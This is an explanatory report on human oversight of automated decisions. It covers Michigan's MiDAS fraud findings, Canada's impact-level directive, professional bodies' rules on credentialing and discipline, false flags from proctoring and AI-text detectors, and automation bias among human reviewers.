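Michigan's unemployment agency went further than Robodebt by also automating accusations of fraud. From October 2013, its system, MiDAS, compared claims with employers' records to find discrepancies. It could spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks, which caused the same kind of error as in Australia.

The software then sent a questionnaire asking, among other things, whether the person had intentionally given false information. People had ten days to reply. Some questionnaires went to online accounts that claimants no longer checked, and if a claimant didn't reply, the software could find fraud by itself. The agency could demand the benefits back plus a penalty of four times the amount, and take money from wages and tax refunds. Someone who had received US$3,000 could owe US$15,000.

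The agency later reviewed its own findings. In the first 22,427 solely automated cases, 93% of the fraud findings were wrong. By August 2017 it had reviewed 62,784 cases from October 2013 to August 2015:

| How the agency found fraud | Cases reviewed | Wrong findings |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

These percentages are shares of the fraud findings, not of all unemployment claims. They come from the agency, which had little reason to exaggerate its mistakes. Findings with human involvement were wrong about half as often, but this does not prove that staff prevented errors, because those cases may have differed from the start. Their 44% error rate is still terrible for accusations of fraud.

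In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their due process rights under its constitution. The state agreed to a US$20 million settlement that October. Many claimants had lost wages or tax refunds years earlier.

### Canada: the impact level decides

Canada's federal government requires a human to make the final decision when the likely impact is high enough. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has been in effect since April 2019, and the government last amended it on 24 June 2025. It binds federal departments as internal policy and does not apply to private companies or provincial governments.

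The directive covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision at any point in the process, even where an officer takes the final decision, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. In this respect the directive resembles the Colorado and Australian privacy rules more than the European one.

Before using a system, the department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four levels.

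| Level | Score | Likely impact | Must a human take the final decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; brief and usually reversible | No |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | No |
| III | 51–75% | High; lasting and hard to reverse | Yes |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; permanent and irreversible | Yes |

Revoking a nurse's licence would probably belong at Level III, because the nurse could lose a job and might not get it back even if the decision were later corrected. A system that only sent licence renewal reminders might be at Level I. Higher levels also have stricter requirements, including for outside review of the system and explanations to the people affected.

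If a department earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk, the tool takes 15% off the system's impact score. A system that scored 55% could therefore fall from Level III to Level II and no longer need a human to make the final decision. Departments earn the deduction through precautions such as testing and consultation, but these do not make a wrong decision easier for the person affected to reverse. Departments also answer the questions themselves, although they must publish the results and update them when the system changes.

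Even when a human makes the final decision under the directive, their involvement can be token. Someone who receives an unfair decision would normally challenge it in court on ordinary administrative-law grounds, and any failure by the department to follow its own policy might be useful evidence.

### Australia's unfinished framework

Australia still has no general law on how federal agencies may automate decisions, more than three years after the Royal Commission recommended considering one. The government consulted on a framework from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated decision-making reform*. In July 2026 it put the Attorney-General in charge of developing the framework.

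Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. It would carry out the Royal Commission's two recommendations on automated decisions, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. Agencies would have to assess risks, explain automated decisions and keep a human accountable for them. With some exceptions, the bill would prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, according to a summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*. Bills introduced by independent members seldom pass without the government's support.

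For now, agencies have to work from the individual statutes, general administrative law and the Ombudsman's guide. The guide is not binding, but its advice addresses several of the failures in this area. It recommends that agencies link each rule in the software to the section of the act it comes from, so that staff can find and change the rule when parliament amends the act. It also recommends that they be able to run older versions of the rules for decisions about earlier periods, and have trained officers ready to decide manually if the system fails.

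The Commonwealth Ombudsman also wants agencies to plan for large-scale errors before they start automating decisions, because software can repeat one mistake in thousands of cases before anyone notices. An agency should know how it would find the people affected and correct their cases without waiting for each to complain.

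## Why do professional bodies require human approval in membership, credentialing and disciplinary cases?

Before a doctor can work at an American hospital, the hospital's credentialing staff check the doctor's licence, training and work history. The association that represents these staff, the National Association Medical Staff Services (NAMSS), holds that AI should never independently determine the outcome in four areas:

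- credentialing, meaning checking and deciding whether a person qualifies for a certificate, licence or professional appointment;
- privileging, which is permission to perform particular procedures at a hospital;
- peer review, in which doctors assess a colleague's work;
- discipline.

This forbids software from making the decision but allows it to help. A hospital could use software to compare a surgeon's application with the licensing board's records and flag an unexplained eight-month gap, as long as people decided what the gap meant. The hospital could not let the software refuse the application or limit the surgeon to simpler operations because of the gap.

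The rule is harder to apply when a committee accepts whatever the software recommends. The software has not literally decided alone, but a token review gives the surgeon little of the protection the rule seems meant to provide.

### Three rules that sound alike

People who call for "human approval" may have different rules in mind. Some only want to stop AI from deciding alone, which would still let software flag a candidate, summarise the case and recommend a penalty. The fictional certification body could claim it already complies with such a rule, because a staff member clicks "approve" on every draft.

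Other professional bodies want a person to approve the AI's output before the decision-makers see it. At the certification body, an investigator would compare the software's summary with the recording and correct it before a disciplinary panel received it. This protects the panel from invented or missing facts, but it doesn't determine how the panel decides. The panel may also trust the summary more because a colleague has checked it. If the investigator can discard a flag raised by the software, one person can end a case without the panel hearing about it.

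The strictest rule bans AI altogether. Invigilators would watch the exams themselves and the panel would see no AI score. A ban stops the software from influencing the panel, but it also rules out useful checks, such as comparing the answers of thousands of candidates to find groups who copied from each other, which no invigilator could do by eye.

A professional body can apply different rules to different tasks. In January 2024, the Institute of Hazardous Materials Management, an American certification body, adopted a policy for a trial of AI in writing exam questions. AI may help experts develop and review exam content, but the experts have the final authority to approve what it produces (IHMM, 2024). The policy covers all AI used for credentialing and allows its use for this work and "for no other purpose". Read literally, this bans the use of AI to flag cheating or judge applications,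 even if a person approves every result.

### What exam regulators and certification bodies require

Ofqual regulates qualifications in England, where some 240 awarding organisations issue about 11 million certificates a year. In September 2023 it told these organisations that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. Ofqual (2024) explained that its rules require human judgement in marking, and that AI might introduce unfairness through bias, mistakes and marks that nobody can explain.

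The requirement for human judgement comes partly from a definition. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* defines an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". Software cannot meet this definition, however accurate it becomes, whereas the concerns about bias and mistakes would matter less if the tools improved.

*Using AI in marking*, a January 2026 blog post by two Ofqual staff, described AI as "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking, but promising for training markers and checking their work. The post also argued that students spend years preparing for exams expecting trained people to mark them. Ofqual updated its policy paper on 16 July 2026, but its regulatory approach "remains the same", according to the notice in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

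The e-Assessment Association (eAA), which promotes technology in assessment, wants regulators to move faster. *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* points out that human markers get tired and drift from the standard, which is why exam boards already use double marking and moderation. It describes a project in which AI agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time, across tens of thousands of responses, and referred lower-confidence responses to people. This answers the concern about accuracy well, although the association doesn't name the project or the subject. It doesn't answer the argument about students' expectations, and Ofqual would have to change its definition of an assessor before software could mark alone.

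Ofqual's rule does not cover marking software that cannot depart from a scheme clearly set by human experts, because Ofqual does not regard such software as AI. A computer can therefore mark a multiple-choice test by itself. Presumably this is allowed because people made the relevant judgements when they wrote the answer key.

The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the largest UK exam boards, has a more detailed rule for work that schools mark themselves. Its *AI Use in Assessments* (2025) allows teachers to use AI to help with marking, but a human assessor must review all the work in full and decide the mark "regardless of the outcomes of an AI tool", and remains responsible for that mark. The assessor's role is therefore much closer to making a fresh decision than to approving the AI's mark.

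Such a rule takes a lot of staff time. If the certification body applied it to suspected cheating in a two-hour exam, a staff member would have to watch two hours of video, which is 180 times as long as the 40 seconds spent approving a draft. NCFE, an awarding organisation that follows the JCQ rule, accepts that human control may use up some of the time that AI saves. It also requires schools and colleges to provide guidance on what to do when the assessor and the software disagree.

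In November 2026 Will van Reyk, director of innovation at a London school, called the JCQ guidance absurd, the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala reported in *ब्रिटेन में गजब का नियम* (2026). He objected that teachers could use any general chatbot without training, and that nobody had shown these chatbots could mark coursework. He also thought it unfair to punish students for using AI while their teachers used it to mark them. His objections are strongest if teachers skip the full review, because the chatbot does little good or harm when a teacher reads every page and sets the mark independently.

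Certification bodies outside the school system often follow ISO/IEC 17024, an international standard for organisations that certify people. ISO (2026) published a new edition in March. The accreditor IAS (2026) has applied it to all new applicants since 1 September, but bodies it had already accredited can still be assessed under the old edition until 31 December if they choose.

In its draft of the new edition, ISO (2025) required a certification body to keep authority over its decisions to grant, suspend or withdraw a certificate, and stated that the body "shall not delegate" them. This clearly prevents a body from leaving the decision to its software supplier, but it may not prevent the body from running the software itself and adopting each result as its own decision.

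Other parts of the draft partly fill this gap. According to ANSI's *How NIST AI Framework Can be Used for ISO/IEC 17024 Compliance*, a certification body that uses AI would have to:

- verify, manage and monitor the AI;
- have subject experts validate its outcomes;
- make sure that staff are competent to use and oversee it;
- provide human oversight;
- demonstrate that the use of AI is valid, reliable and fair;
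- disclose the use of AI and obtain acknowledgement.

Human oversight does not have to include approving each result, and expert validation could mean testing only a sample. A body could therefore argue that it met both requirements even if nobody had considered a particular candidate's case.

The draft also allowed an autonomous system to invigilate exams remotely if it met the standard's other requirements. The final draft still permitted AI in invigilation, Quality Magazine reports. Ofqual, England's regulator, is stricter. It told awarding organisations in December 2023 that using AI as the sole remote invigilator was "unlikely to be compliant" with its rules. The same exam software might therefore be acceptable to an international accreditor but not to Ofqual. Both positions concern who watches the exam, which is separate from deciding whether someone who looks suspicious should lose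 a credential.

| Policy | What AI may do | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| NAMSS | Assist | Determine the outcome |
| Ofqual | Support and check human marking | Make the judgement on marks |
| JCQ | Help teachers mark | Review all the work and set the mark themselves |
| ISO, 2025 draft | Support certification, including invigilation | Oversee the AI and validate its outcomes |
| IHMM | Help write and review exam content only | Approve the content |

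### Bylaws name the decision-maker

Many associations have bylaws that give decisions about members to a particular committee. If the bylaws say that the disciplinary committee may expel a member, an expulsion by software or by anyone else, even the chief executive, is open to challenge.

The English Court of Appeal applied this principle to a statutory scheme in *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953). A port manager had suspended several dockers, but the scheme gave that power to the local dock labour board, which could not delegate it. The suspensions were therefore void, even though a human had made the decision and may have considered it carefully.

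Bylaws are therefore a strong reason for the named committee to decide, at least until the association changes them. Members could, for example, vote to let software renew memberships automatically, which would be sensible for routine renewals.

American hospitals have less freedom because they must follow federal conditions on appointing doctors to receive payments from Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older people. A hospital's medical staff must examine candidates' credentials and make recommendations, which its governing body must consider before making appointments. Software can prepare the file, but a hospital that let it replace either step would risk breaching these conditions.

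Requiring human approval does not guarantee a careful decision. A committee can approve 60 applications in a single vote after reading only a list of names. The right people are then responsible under the bylaws, but they may know almost nothing about the applicants.

### When a private body controls a livelihood

Courts usually leave clubs to run their own affairs, but they are more willing to intervene when an association can stop someone from earning a living.

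In *Lee v Showmen's Guild* (1952), a committee of the guild, a British association of fairground operators, fined a member £100 for unfair competition after a dispute over a pitch. When he didn't pay, he faced losing his membership and his access to many fairs. The Court of Appeal held that his conduct could not amount to unfair competition under the guild's rules, so the committee had no power to fine him. It also held that the guild could not make its committee the final judge of what the rules meant in law.

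*Nagle v Feilden* (1966) extended this protection to someone who was not a member. The Jockey Club, which controlled flat horse racing in Britain, refused to license Florence Nagle as a trainer because she was a woman. She had no contract with the club, but the Court of Appeal held that she had an arguable case against a monopoly that arbitrarily shut people out of their trade. The club then gave her a licence, so her claim never went to trial.

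California's courts have developed a more definite right to fair procedure. Associations of orthodontists rejected a membership application from Leon Pinsker, a dentist, because of his professional arrangement with another dentist. The California Supreme Court ruled in 1969 that he was entitled to fair consideration, because membership was a practical necessity for success in the specialty. In 1974, it ruled that the associations had to tell him the reason for the proposed rejection and give him a fair chance to respond. They could choose the procedure, which did not have to resemble a trial.

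In *Potvin v Metropolitan Life Insurance* (2000), the same court extended the principle to an insurer that had removed a doctor from its list of preferred providers. The contract let either side end the arrangement without giving a reason, but the court held that the insurer still had to follow fair procedure if it was powerful enough that removal would significantly impair an ordinary, competent doctor's ability to practise in the area. The court did not decide whether this insurer was that powerful.

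A certification body in California should therefore be careful about relying on its terms and conditions. Even if candidates agreed to automated penalties when they booked the exam, a court could still require the body to hear them if they need the credential to work in their field. The right is much less likely to apply to an optional certificate that few employers ask for.

The courts required associations to follow their own rules, have a rational reason and, in Pinsker's case, listen before deciding. These cases do not show that a human must make every decision, because people made all the decisions that the courts criticised, and the Jockey Club would have treated Nagle just as unfairly if a computer had applied its policy. The certification body would still not meet the requirement to listen if its approver only spent longer on each draft, because candidates cannot respond until after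 the penalty.

None of these four cases raised the question of whether a hearing by AI alone could ever be fair, but they do make it risky to let software run the hearing. Older exam software could not consider a doctor's letter about a tremor. A current language model can read the letter and write a plausible reply, so it is no longer enough to object that software cannot understand the candidate. But the association still has to defend its reading of the rules and its reasons in court, which is much easier if committee members have considered the letter and can explain why they rejected it.

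JCQ gives a more practical reason to involve people when a student is suspected of misusing AI in coursework. It considers those who work with the student regularly, and know the standard of their work, usually best placed to judge. A teacher may remember, for example, that the student argued the same unusual point in class a month earlier. This is a good reason to leave the decision to someone who knows the student, but a weak reason to leave it to an administrator who has never met them.

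### Peer review and immunity from damages

American doctors who review a colleague's work may worry that the colleague will sue them. The federal Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986 protects hospitals, reviewers and some professional societies from most claims for damages if the review meets four standards. The reviewers must act:

- in the reasonable belief that the action furthers the quality of health care;
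- after a reasonable effort to obtain the facts;
- after adequate notice and hearing procedures, or other procedures that are fair in the circumstances;
- in the reasonable belief that the facts known after that effort justify the action.

Suppose a hospital's software calculates that a surgeon's patients have twice the usual rate of complications and recommends suspending her privileges. Her patients may have been much sicker than average, or another surgeon's operations may be in her file. If the committee suspended her based only on the software's output, she could argue that it had made no reasonable effort to obtain the facts. The suspension would be much easier to defend if colleagues had read the patient records and the committee had heard her explanation.

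The act also describes a hearing that counts as adequate. The doctor receives the reasons for the proposed action and has at least 30 days to request a hearing. The hearing takes place before an arbitrator, a hearing officer or a panel of individuals, none of whom may be in direct economic competition with the doctor. The doctor can bring a lawyer, call and cross-examine witnesses, and receive a written recommendation that states its basis. This procedure is clearly designed for a human decision-maker, since it is hard to see how an AI system could be a "panel of individuals".

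However, the act does not require this exact hearing, and a hospital that departs from it does not automatically lose its immunity, because other procedures may also be fair. Courts also presume that a review met the four standards unless the doctor shows otherwise, so a committee that gave too much weight to a score might still be immune.

The act allows a hospital to suspend privileges immediately if failing to do so could put someone's health in imminent danger, provided that notice and a hearing follow. The hospital may also suspend or restrict privileges for up to 14 days while it investigates whether further action is needed. In these situations, later review can be enough for immunity. But if software triggered the suspension automatically, a court might ask whether anyone reasonably believed there was such a danger.

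The immunity doesn't cover civil rights claims or prevent a doctor from asking a court to reinstate her, and the hearing rules protect doctors and dentists but not nurses or other staff. The certification body in the running example could rely on the act only if it were a medical professional society that reviewed its members' competence or conduct through a formal peer review process.

A mistake in peer review can also affect a doctor's career for years. If a hospital restricts a doctor's privileges for more than 30 days because of competence or conduct, it must report the restriction to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a confidential federal database. Other hospitals must check the database when that doctor applies to them. A surgeon who loses privileges because of a faulty score may have to explain the report in every later application, unless the hospital corrects it.

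The act gives professional bodies the most specific reason to require a human decision, because it offers a financial benefit to those that investigate and hold a proper hearing. The benefit applies mainly to decisions against a doctor, so it gives a hospital little reason to have a committee look at every uncontroversial renewal, although the hospital's bylaws and the Medicare conditions may still require this.

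### Confidential files and checks at the source

Some of the reasons professional bodies give for restricting AI concern confidentiality rather than who makes the decision. Peer-review files can contain patient records, complaints and frank comments from colleagues. State laws often protect these files from disclosure in lawsuits. A reviewer who pastes one into a public chatbot could breach confidentiality and give the opposing party an argument that the protection no longer applies.

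The Council of Medical Specialty Societies (CMSS, 2025) advises its members to presume that nobody should put sensitive data, including membership data, into a large language model. Legal and IT staff can grant an exception after reviewing the tool and its terms of service. For an association that has not granted one, the advice works much like a ban on using chatbots for membership cases.

Confidentiality is a reason to choose software carefully, but it doesn't justify requiring human approval. A hospital could run a model on its own servers and keep every file inside the building, and the model could still make terrible decisions. Human approval doesn't guarantee confidentiality either, because a committee can leak a file.

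IHMM's policy also describes its "overriding concern" as protecting the organisation against litigation and protecting the accredited status of its credentials. Much of the policy is about copyright in AI-generated exam questions. Concern about copyright explains why experts must approve the questions and why the AI must identify the source of each one, but not why a person should decide whether a candidate cheated.

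Accreditors' rules on checking credentials mainly support accuracy. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the National Committee for Quality Assurance, which accredits health plans, require organisations to verify key credentials with the original source or an approved equivalent. For a medical licence, this means checking with the state licensing board, because a doctor can forge or alter a certificate.

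A chatbot's statement that a doctor "appears to be licensed" would not meet this requirement, because the chatbot is not the source. Software that retrieves the record directly from the board could meet it, and would probably be more reliable than a clerk reading a photocopy. But if the record shows an old disciplinary order, the hospital still needs its committee to decide whether the order matters for the job.

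## How often do these tools wrongly flag or accuse people?

A tool that wrongly flags only a small share of honest people can still produce mostly false flags, because honest people usually far outnumber dishonest ones. Suppose the fictional certification body examines 5,000 candidates, 50 of whom cheat. Its software correctly flags 45 of the cheats (90%) and wrongly flags 99 of the 4,950 honest candidates (2%). Only 45 of the 144 flags (31%) are right. If the approver accepts every draft, the body will penalise more than twice as many innocent people as guilty ones.

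The supplier could truthfully advertise this software as 98% accurate, since it classifies 4,896 of the 5,000 candidates correctly. But software that never flagged anyone would classify 99% of them correctly, so overall accuracy is almost useless for judging whether a flag is correct.

The share of flagged candidates who cheated is p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f), where p is the share of all candidates who cheat, s is the share of cheaters the software flags, and f is the share of honest candidates it flags.

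| Cheats among 5,000 | Cheats caught | Honest candidates wrongly flagged | True flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 2% | 45 | 99 | 31% |
| 10 | 90% | 2% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 500 | 90% | 2% | 450 | 90 | 83% |
| 50 | 100% | 2% | 50 | 99 | 34% |
| 50 | 90% | 0.2% | 45 | 10 | 82% |

Reducing false flags helps far more than catching every cheat, which makes little difference because the 99 false flags remain. With 50 cheats, most flags are right only if the software wrongly flags fewer than about 0.9% of honest candidates.

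A supplier's own test can also mislead a buyer. If half the people in the test cheated, 98% of this software's flags would be correct, compared with only 31% at the certification body.

### The California bar exam of October 2020

California held its first online bar exam, the test for new lawyers, in October 2020. The State Bar of California counted 9,301 examinees, 8,920 of them online. ExamSoft's software recorded them, and an AI tool then searched the recordings for anomalies such as someone leaving the room or having a drink in view. A human proctor separately reviewed each recording, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Cheating Scandal Aside, New Remote Bar Looks a Lot Like Old One* (2021).

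This screening flagged 3,190 people, or 36% of those who sat the exam online. ABA Journal's *While many jurisdictions had few or no online bar exam testing violations* reports that the State Bar sent 432 of them a notice of an alleged violation. By 8 January 2021, the State Bar had upheld 47 notices, and six were pending. ABA Journal's *California releases bar exam results* adds that the State Bar had not upheld 376. These notices total 429, which matches Bloomberg Tax's figure for the number sent but leaves three of the 432 unexplained.

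The State Bar therefore found a breach in about 1.5% of the flagged cases and 11% of the cases in which it sent a notice. If everyone not found in breach was honest, the screening wrongly flagged about 35% of honest examinees. That estimate is probably slightly too high, because the State Bar required "clear and convincing evidence" and may have cleared some people who cheated. But a breach did not have to involve cheating. Lawyers for the examinees said the notices cited eyes out of the webcam's view, audio that did not work and absences from the computer.

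The State Bar said its staff had reviewed the videos before the notices went out, but Erin Joyce, a lawyer for some of the accused, said it had sent them without human review to save time. ExamSoft called the allegation "highly irregular", saying its clients' staff review each file. One of Joyce's clients received a notice because the facial recognition software marked him "not present" during exams he had completed. The State Bar later cleared him.

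Bloomberg Law's *Ninety Percent of Suspected Cheaters Cleared by California Bar* reports that people sanctioned for "disputable violations" could request a hearing and see the video, but Joyce said the State Bar was claiming no appeal existed.

New York, which also used ExamSoft, investigated 13 of its 5,150 online examinees and had closed nine of those cases without further action. California sent notices to 4.8% of its online examinees, about 19 times New York's rate of investigation. Californians are unlikely to have cheated 19 times as often, so the two authorities probably differed in how readily they turned a flag into an accusation, a choice that ExamSoft leaves to its clients.

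### A proctoring company stops selling unchecked reports

ProctorU, an American company that supervises online exams, used to sell a cheap package that sent AI-generated incident reports straight to instructors. The instructors were supposed to review them but, according to Inside Higher Ed, weren't doing so. In May 2021 the company withdrew its fully automated services.

ProctorU (2021) found that schools and testing bodies reviewed only about 11% of the sessions its AI flagged. An audit at the University of Iowa found that 14% were reviewed there. Some flags were trivial, since the software could react to a student rubbing their eyes or a dog barking. But instructors had little time to check. ProctorU estimated that reviewing the recordings of a one-hour exam for 150 students could take nine hours.

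The low review rate does not mean that schools punished the other 89%. ProctorU left findings of misconduct to its clients, and many may have ignored the reports, which would have spared honest students but also let cheating go unpunished. The company sells human supervision, so it had a commercial reason to recommend it, but admitting that most clients did not check its flags was unflattering. EFF, a digital civil liberties group, welcomed the change but argued that students still needed due process and a way to appeal.

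### Nearly 6,000 referrals at an Australian university

Internal documents from Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 referrals for alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI (Bergin, 2025, *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*). The university called these figures "substantially overstated". It said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, and that about half of the confirmed breaches involved AI.

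These numbers are hard to reconcile. If only 10% of referrals concerned something other than AI, and these produced half of the confirmed breaches, then at most 20% of all referrals led to a confirmed breach. A quarter were dismissed, so more than half must have had some other outcome, or none yet. Either the internal figures are wrong, as the university suggests, or a great many AI cases ended with neither a confirmed breach nor a formal dismissal.

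The dismissals do not show how often the university's Turnitin AI detector was wrong, because they cover every kind of misconduct. A university may also dismiss a case for lack of evidence even if the student did use AI, and this university may have upheld some false accusations.

In *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases*, Australian Catholic University told staff not to use its AI detector as the sole evidence for an allegation, and it said it immediately dismissed any case that rested on the detector alone. But emails and documents that the broadcaster ABC obtained indicate that the university regularly relied on the detector's report alone. One paramedic student received a report that marked 84% of an essay as AI-written. When the student asked for further evidence, the university sent the same essay without the highlighting.

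Staff also asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories, which the university says it no longer does. A nursing student's transcript read "results withheld" during the six months she waited for the university to clear her, and she believes this is partly why she didn't get a graduate job. The university dropped the detector in March 2025 after finding it ineffective.

### AI-text detectors and application essays

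Much of the concern about AI-text detectors and second-language writers goes back to a 2023 study in which Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English test essays by Chinese students and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the Chinese students' essays and 5.1% of the American ones, as Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický recount in *Different Time, Different Language* (2026). A limited vocabulary makes text easier for a language model to predict, and some detectors treated predictable text as a sign of AI. According to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), false flags fell significantly when ChatGPT made the Chinese students' word choices sound more native.

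Leading commercial detectors now do much better. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on applications to an American master's programme. Applicants from 2020 to 2022 wrote their essays before they could easily have used ChatGPT, so flags on those essays were almost certainly false. At strict settings, GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.8% of these applicants and Pangram 0.3%. The researchers found no higher rate among international applicants or people who had taken an English-language test.

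The settings made a large difference. Also counting essays that the detectors labelled "mixed", at any level of confidence, raised the share of applicants wrongly flagged to 5–7% for GPTZero and 6–12% for Pangram. At the strict setting, GPTZero wrongly flagged no more than 0.3% of essays in any year, but the risk for each applicant was higher because each submitted at least five essays.

In 2025 GPTZero flagged 56% of applicants at the strict setting, or about 560 in every 1,000. If the error rate was still 0.8%, no more than eight of those 560 flags would be false. More than 98% would then be right, compared with 31% at the certification body, mainly because so many applicants used AI. The programme did not itself screen essays with detectors, so these figures do not show that anyone lost a place because of a false flag.

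Other tests of commercial detectors also found few false flags on untouched human writing. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found that Pangram wrongly flagged 1 of 5,000 human-written abstracts, but missed between 26.5% and 45.2% of AI-rewritten ones, depending on the field. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, found no false flags from Pangram or GPTZero on 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. With a sample of that size, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

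People who write a text themselves and then have AI improve it face a much higher risk. When Karr and colleagues had a language model polish the abstracts, the detectors flagged between 38% and 80% of them, depending on the detector and the period. The detectors were right that AI had changed the wording, but a university that allows help with language would be accusing these writers of something it permits if it acted on these flags. The researchers told the model to rewrite the prose, so the rates for simple grammar corrections might be lower.

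Openly available detectors vary widely in how often they wrongly flag human writing. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 of them on documents that second-language writers of English had produced before ChatGPT. One detector flagged almost none of the documents and another flagged all of them. The researchers used the same cut-off for all 13 detectors, so the worst results partly reflect a cut-off that didn't suit the detector. Editing by a human professional also changed the results, raising one detector's false-flag rate from 20% to 27% and lowering another's from 17% to 8%.

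The evidence on second-language writers is now mixed. Pratama (2025) tested GPTZero and two other tools in *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* and found that their weaknesses disproportionately affected non-native speakers. Al Ali and colleagues found no systematic bias in Czech, where learners' grammatical mistakes made their writing harder to predict. However, a simple detector they trained mostly on news and magazines wrongly flagged 80% of thesis abstracts written before ChatGPT. An organisation therefore needs error rates for the kinds of text and people it deals with.

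Autistic writers may also be slightly more likely to be wrongly flagged. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) found that a detector flagged 1.9% of posts from Reddit forums for autistic people and 1.5% from general forums. The detector dates from 2019, and the researchers could not be sure who was autistic or whether some posts really were AI-generated.

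### Which errors can a reviewer see?

Some false flags are easy to recognise from the file. A reviewer who plays the recording can hear the dog barking, or see that the man the software marked "not present" is sitting at his desk. If a credential check attaches a disciplinary order to the wrong doctor, the licence number may reveal the mistake. Anyone who compared Robodebt's calculation with people's fortnightly reports could see the averaging.

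A candidate's gaze is harder to judge. A recording may show that they looked away for ten seconds, but not whether they were reading notes or thinking. An accusation of cheating may therefore be false even when the software correctly detects that the candidate looked away.

An AI-text score can leave a reviewer with nothing to check. Plagiarism software can point to a matching source, but Chambers and Kelley note that AI detectors cannot provide comparable evidence. Rereading the text does not help much either. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, readers correctly identified only 5 of 30 human-written texts. The admissions officers whom Isley and colleagues tested did better than chance, but of the essays they suspected were AI-written, GPTZero did not classify about a third as such.

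Australian Catholic University's *Introducing SAMMS*, a guide to its misconduct system, tells staff to look for other signs, such as false references. A reviewer can look up a reference and confirm that it doesn't exist. Without such a sign, the reviewer needs evidence from outside the file, such as earlier drafts or a conversation with the writer, and an honest person who kept no drafts may have little to offer.

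At the certification body, the software misses five of the 50 cheats. Their cases never reach the approver, so even a perfect review of every drafted penalty would not find them.

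## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Human reviewers sometimes catch the machine's mistakes. In experiments, people often accept a machine's wrong advice and also reject a good deal of its correct advice. Review can therefore remove some errors and add others. Reviewers tend to do best when they know something the software does not.

### Automation bias and its opposite

An approver at the certification body shows automation bias if they accept a score of 83 without checking it, despite the eye condition recorded in the candidate's file. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, when people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, when they miss a problem the software did not flag. Signing a false accusation is an error of commission, while never opening the recordings of the five cheats the software missed is an error of omission.

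The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, which here means rejecting correct advice. An approver who distrusts the software might dismiss a correct flag and let someone who cheated keep the credential. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured both tendencies in people at the US Military Academy and in the general public, and found automation bias rates of 9.0% or less in each group. It could count only errors of commission, because participants had no chance to correct anything the AI had not raised.

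Other experiments found much higher rates. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked. The AI's suggestion was deliberately wrong for 12 of 40 images. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Part of each gap may be because correct suggestions helped the radiologists. Still, even the most experienced group rated more than half of the images incorrectly when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

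Advice from people can have the same effect. Gaube and colleagues gave doctors advice that people had written, but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made the doctors less accurate whichever label it carried.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions labelled as AI when correcting them took extra work. Participants with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. An approver who can accept a penalty with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it faces the same temptation to let a mistake stand.

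### Biased hiring advice

*No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), by Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington and Indiana University, tested whether people would resist racially biased recommendations. It analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 people recruited online in the United States, most of whom were not experienced recruiters. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white and two were from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unsuitable, so anyone who avoided that candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

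Without advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. But when a simulated AI with a moderate bias favoured white candidates for high-status jobs 74% of the time, participants who saw its advice did so 75% of the time. When the AI recommended only one group for these jobs, participants favoured that group about 90% of the time, whichever group it was. The recommendations influenced even people who rated them as poor. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to shift some choices by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

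The four candidates were equally good, so participants could follow the AI without choosing anyone worse, and may have used it as a tie-breaker. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would accept an obviously bad recommendation. It still shows why bias is hard for a reviewer to catch, because each recommendation looked reasonable by itself and the pattern only becomes clear across many decisions. A reviewer handling one case at a time may never see those decisions together.

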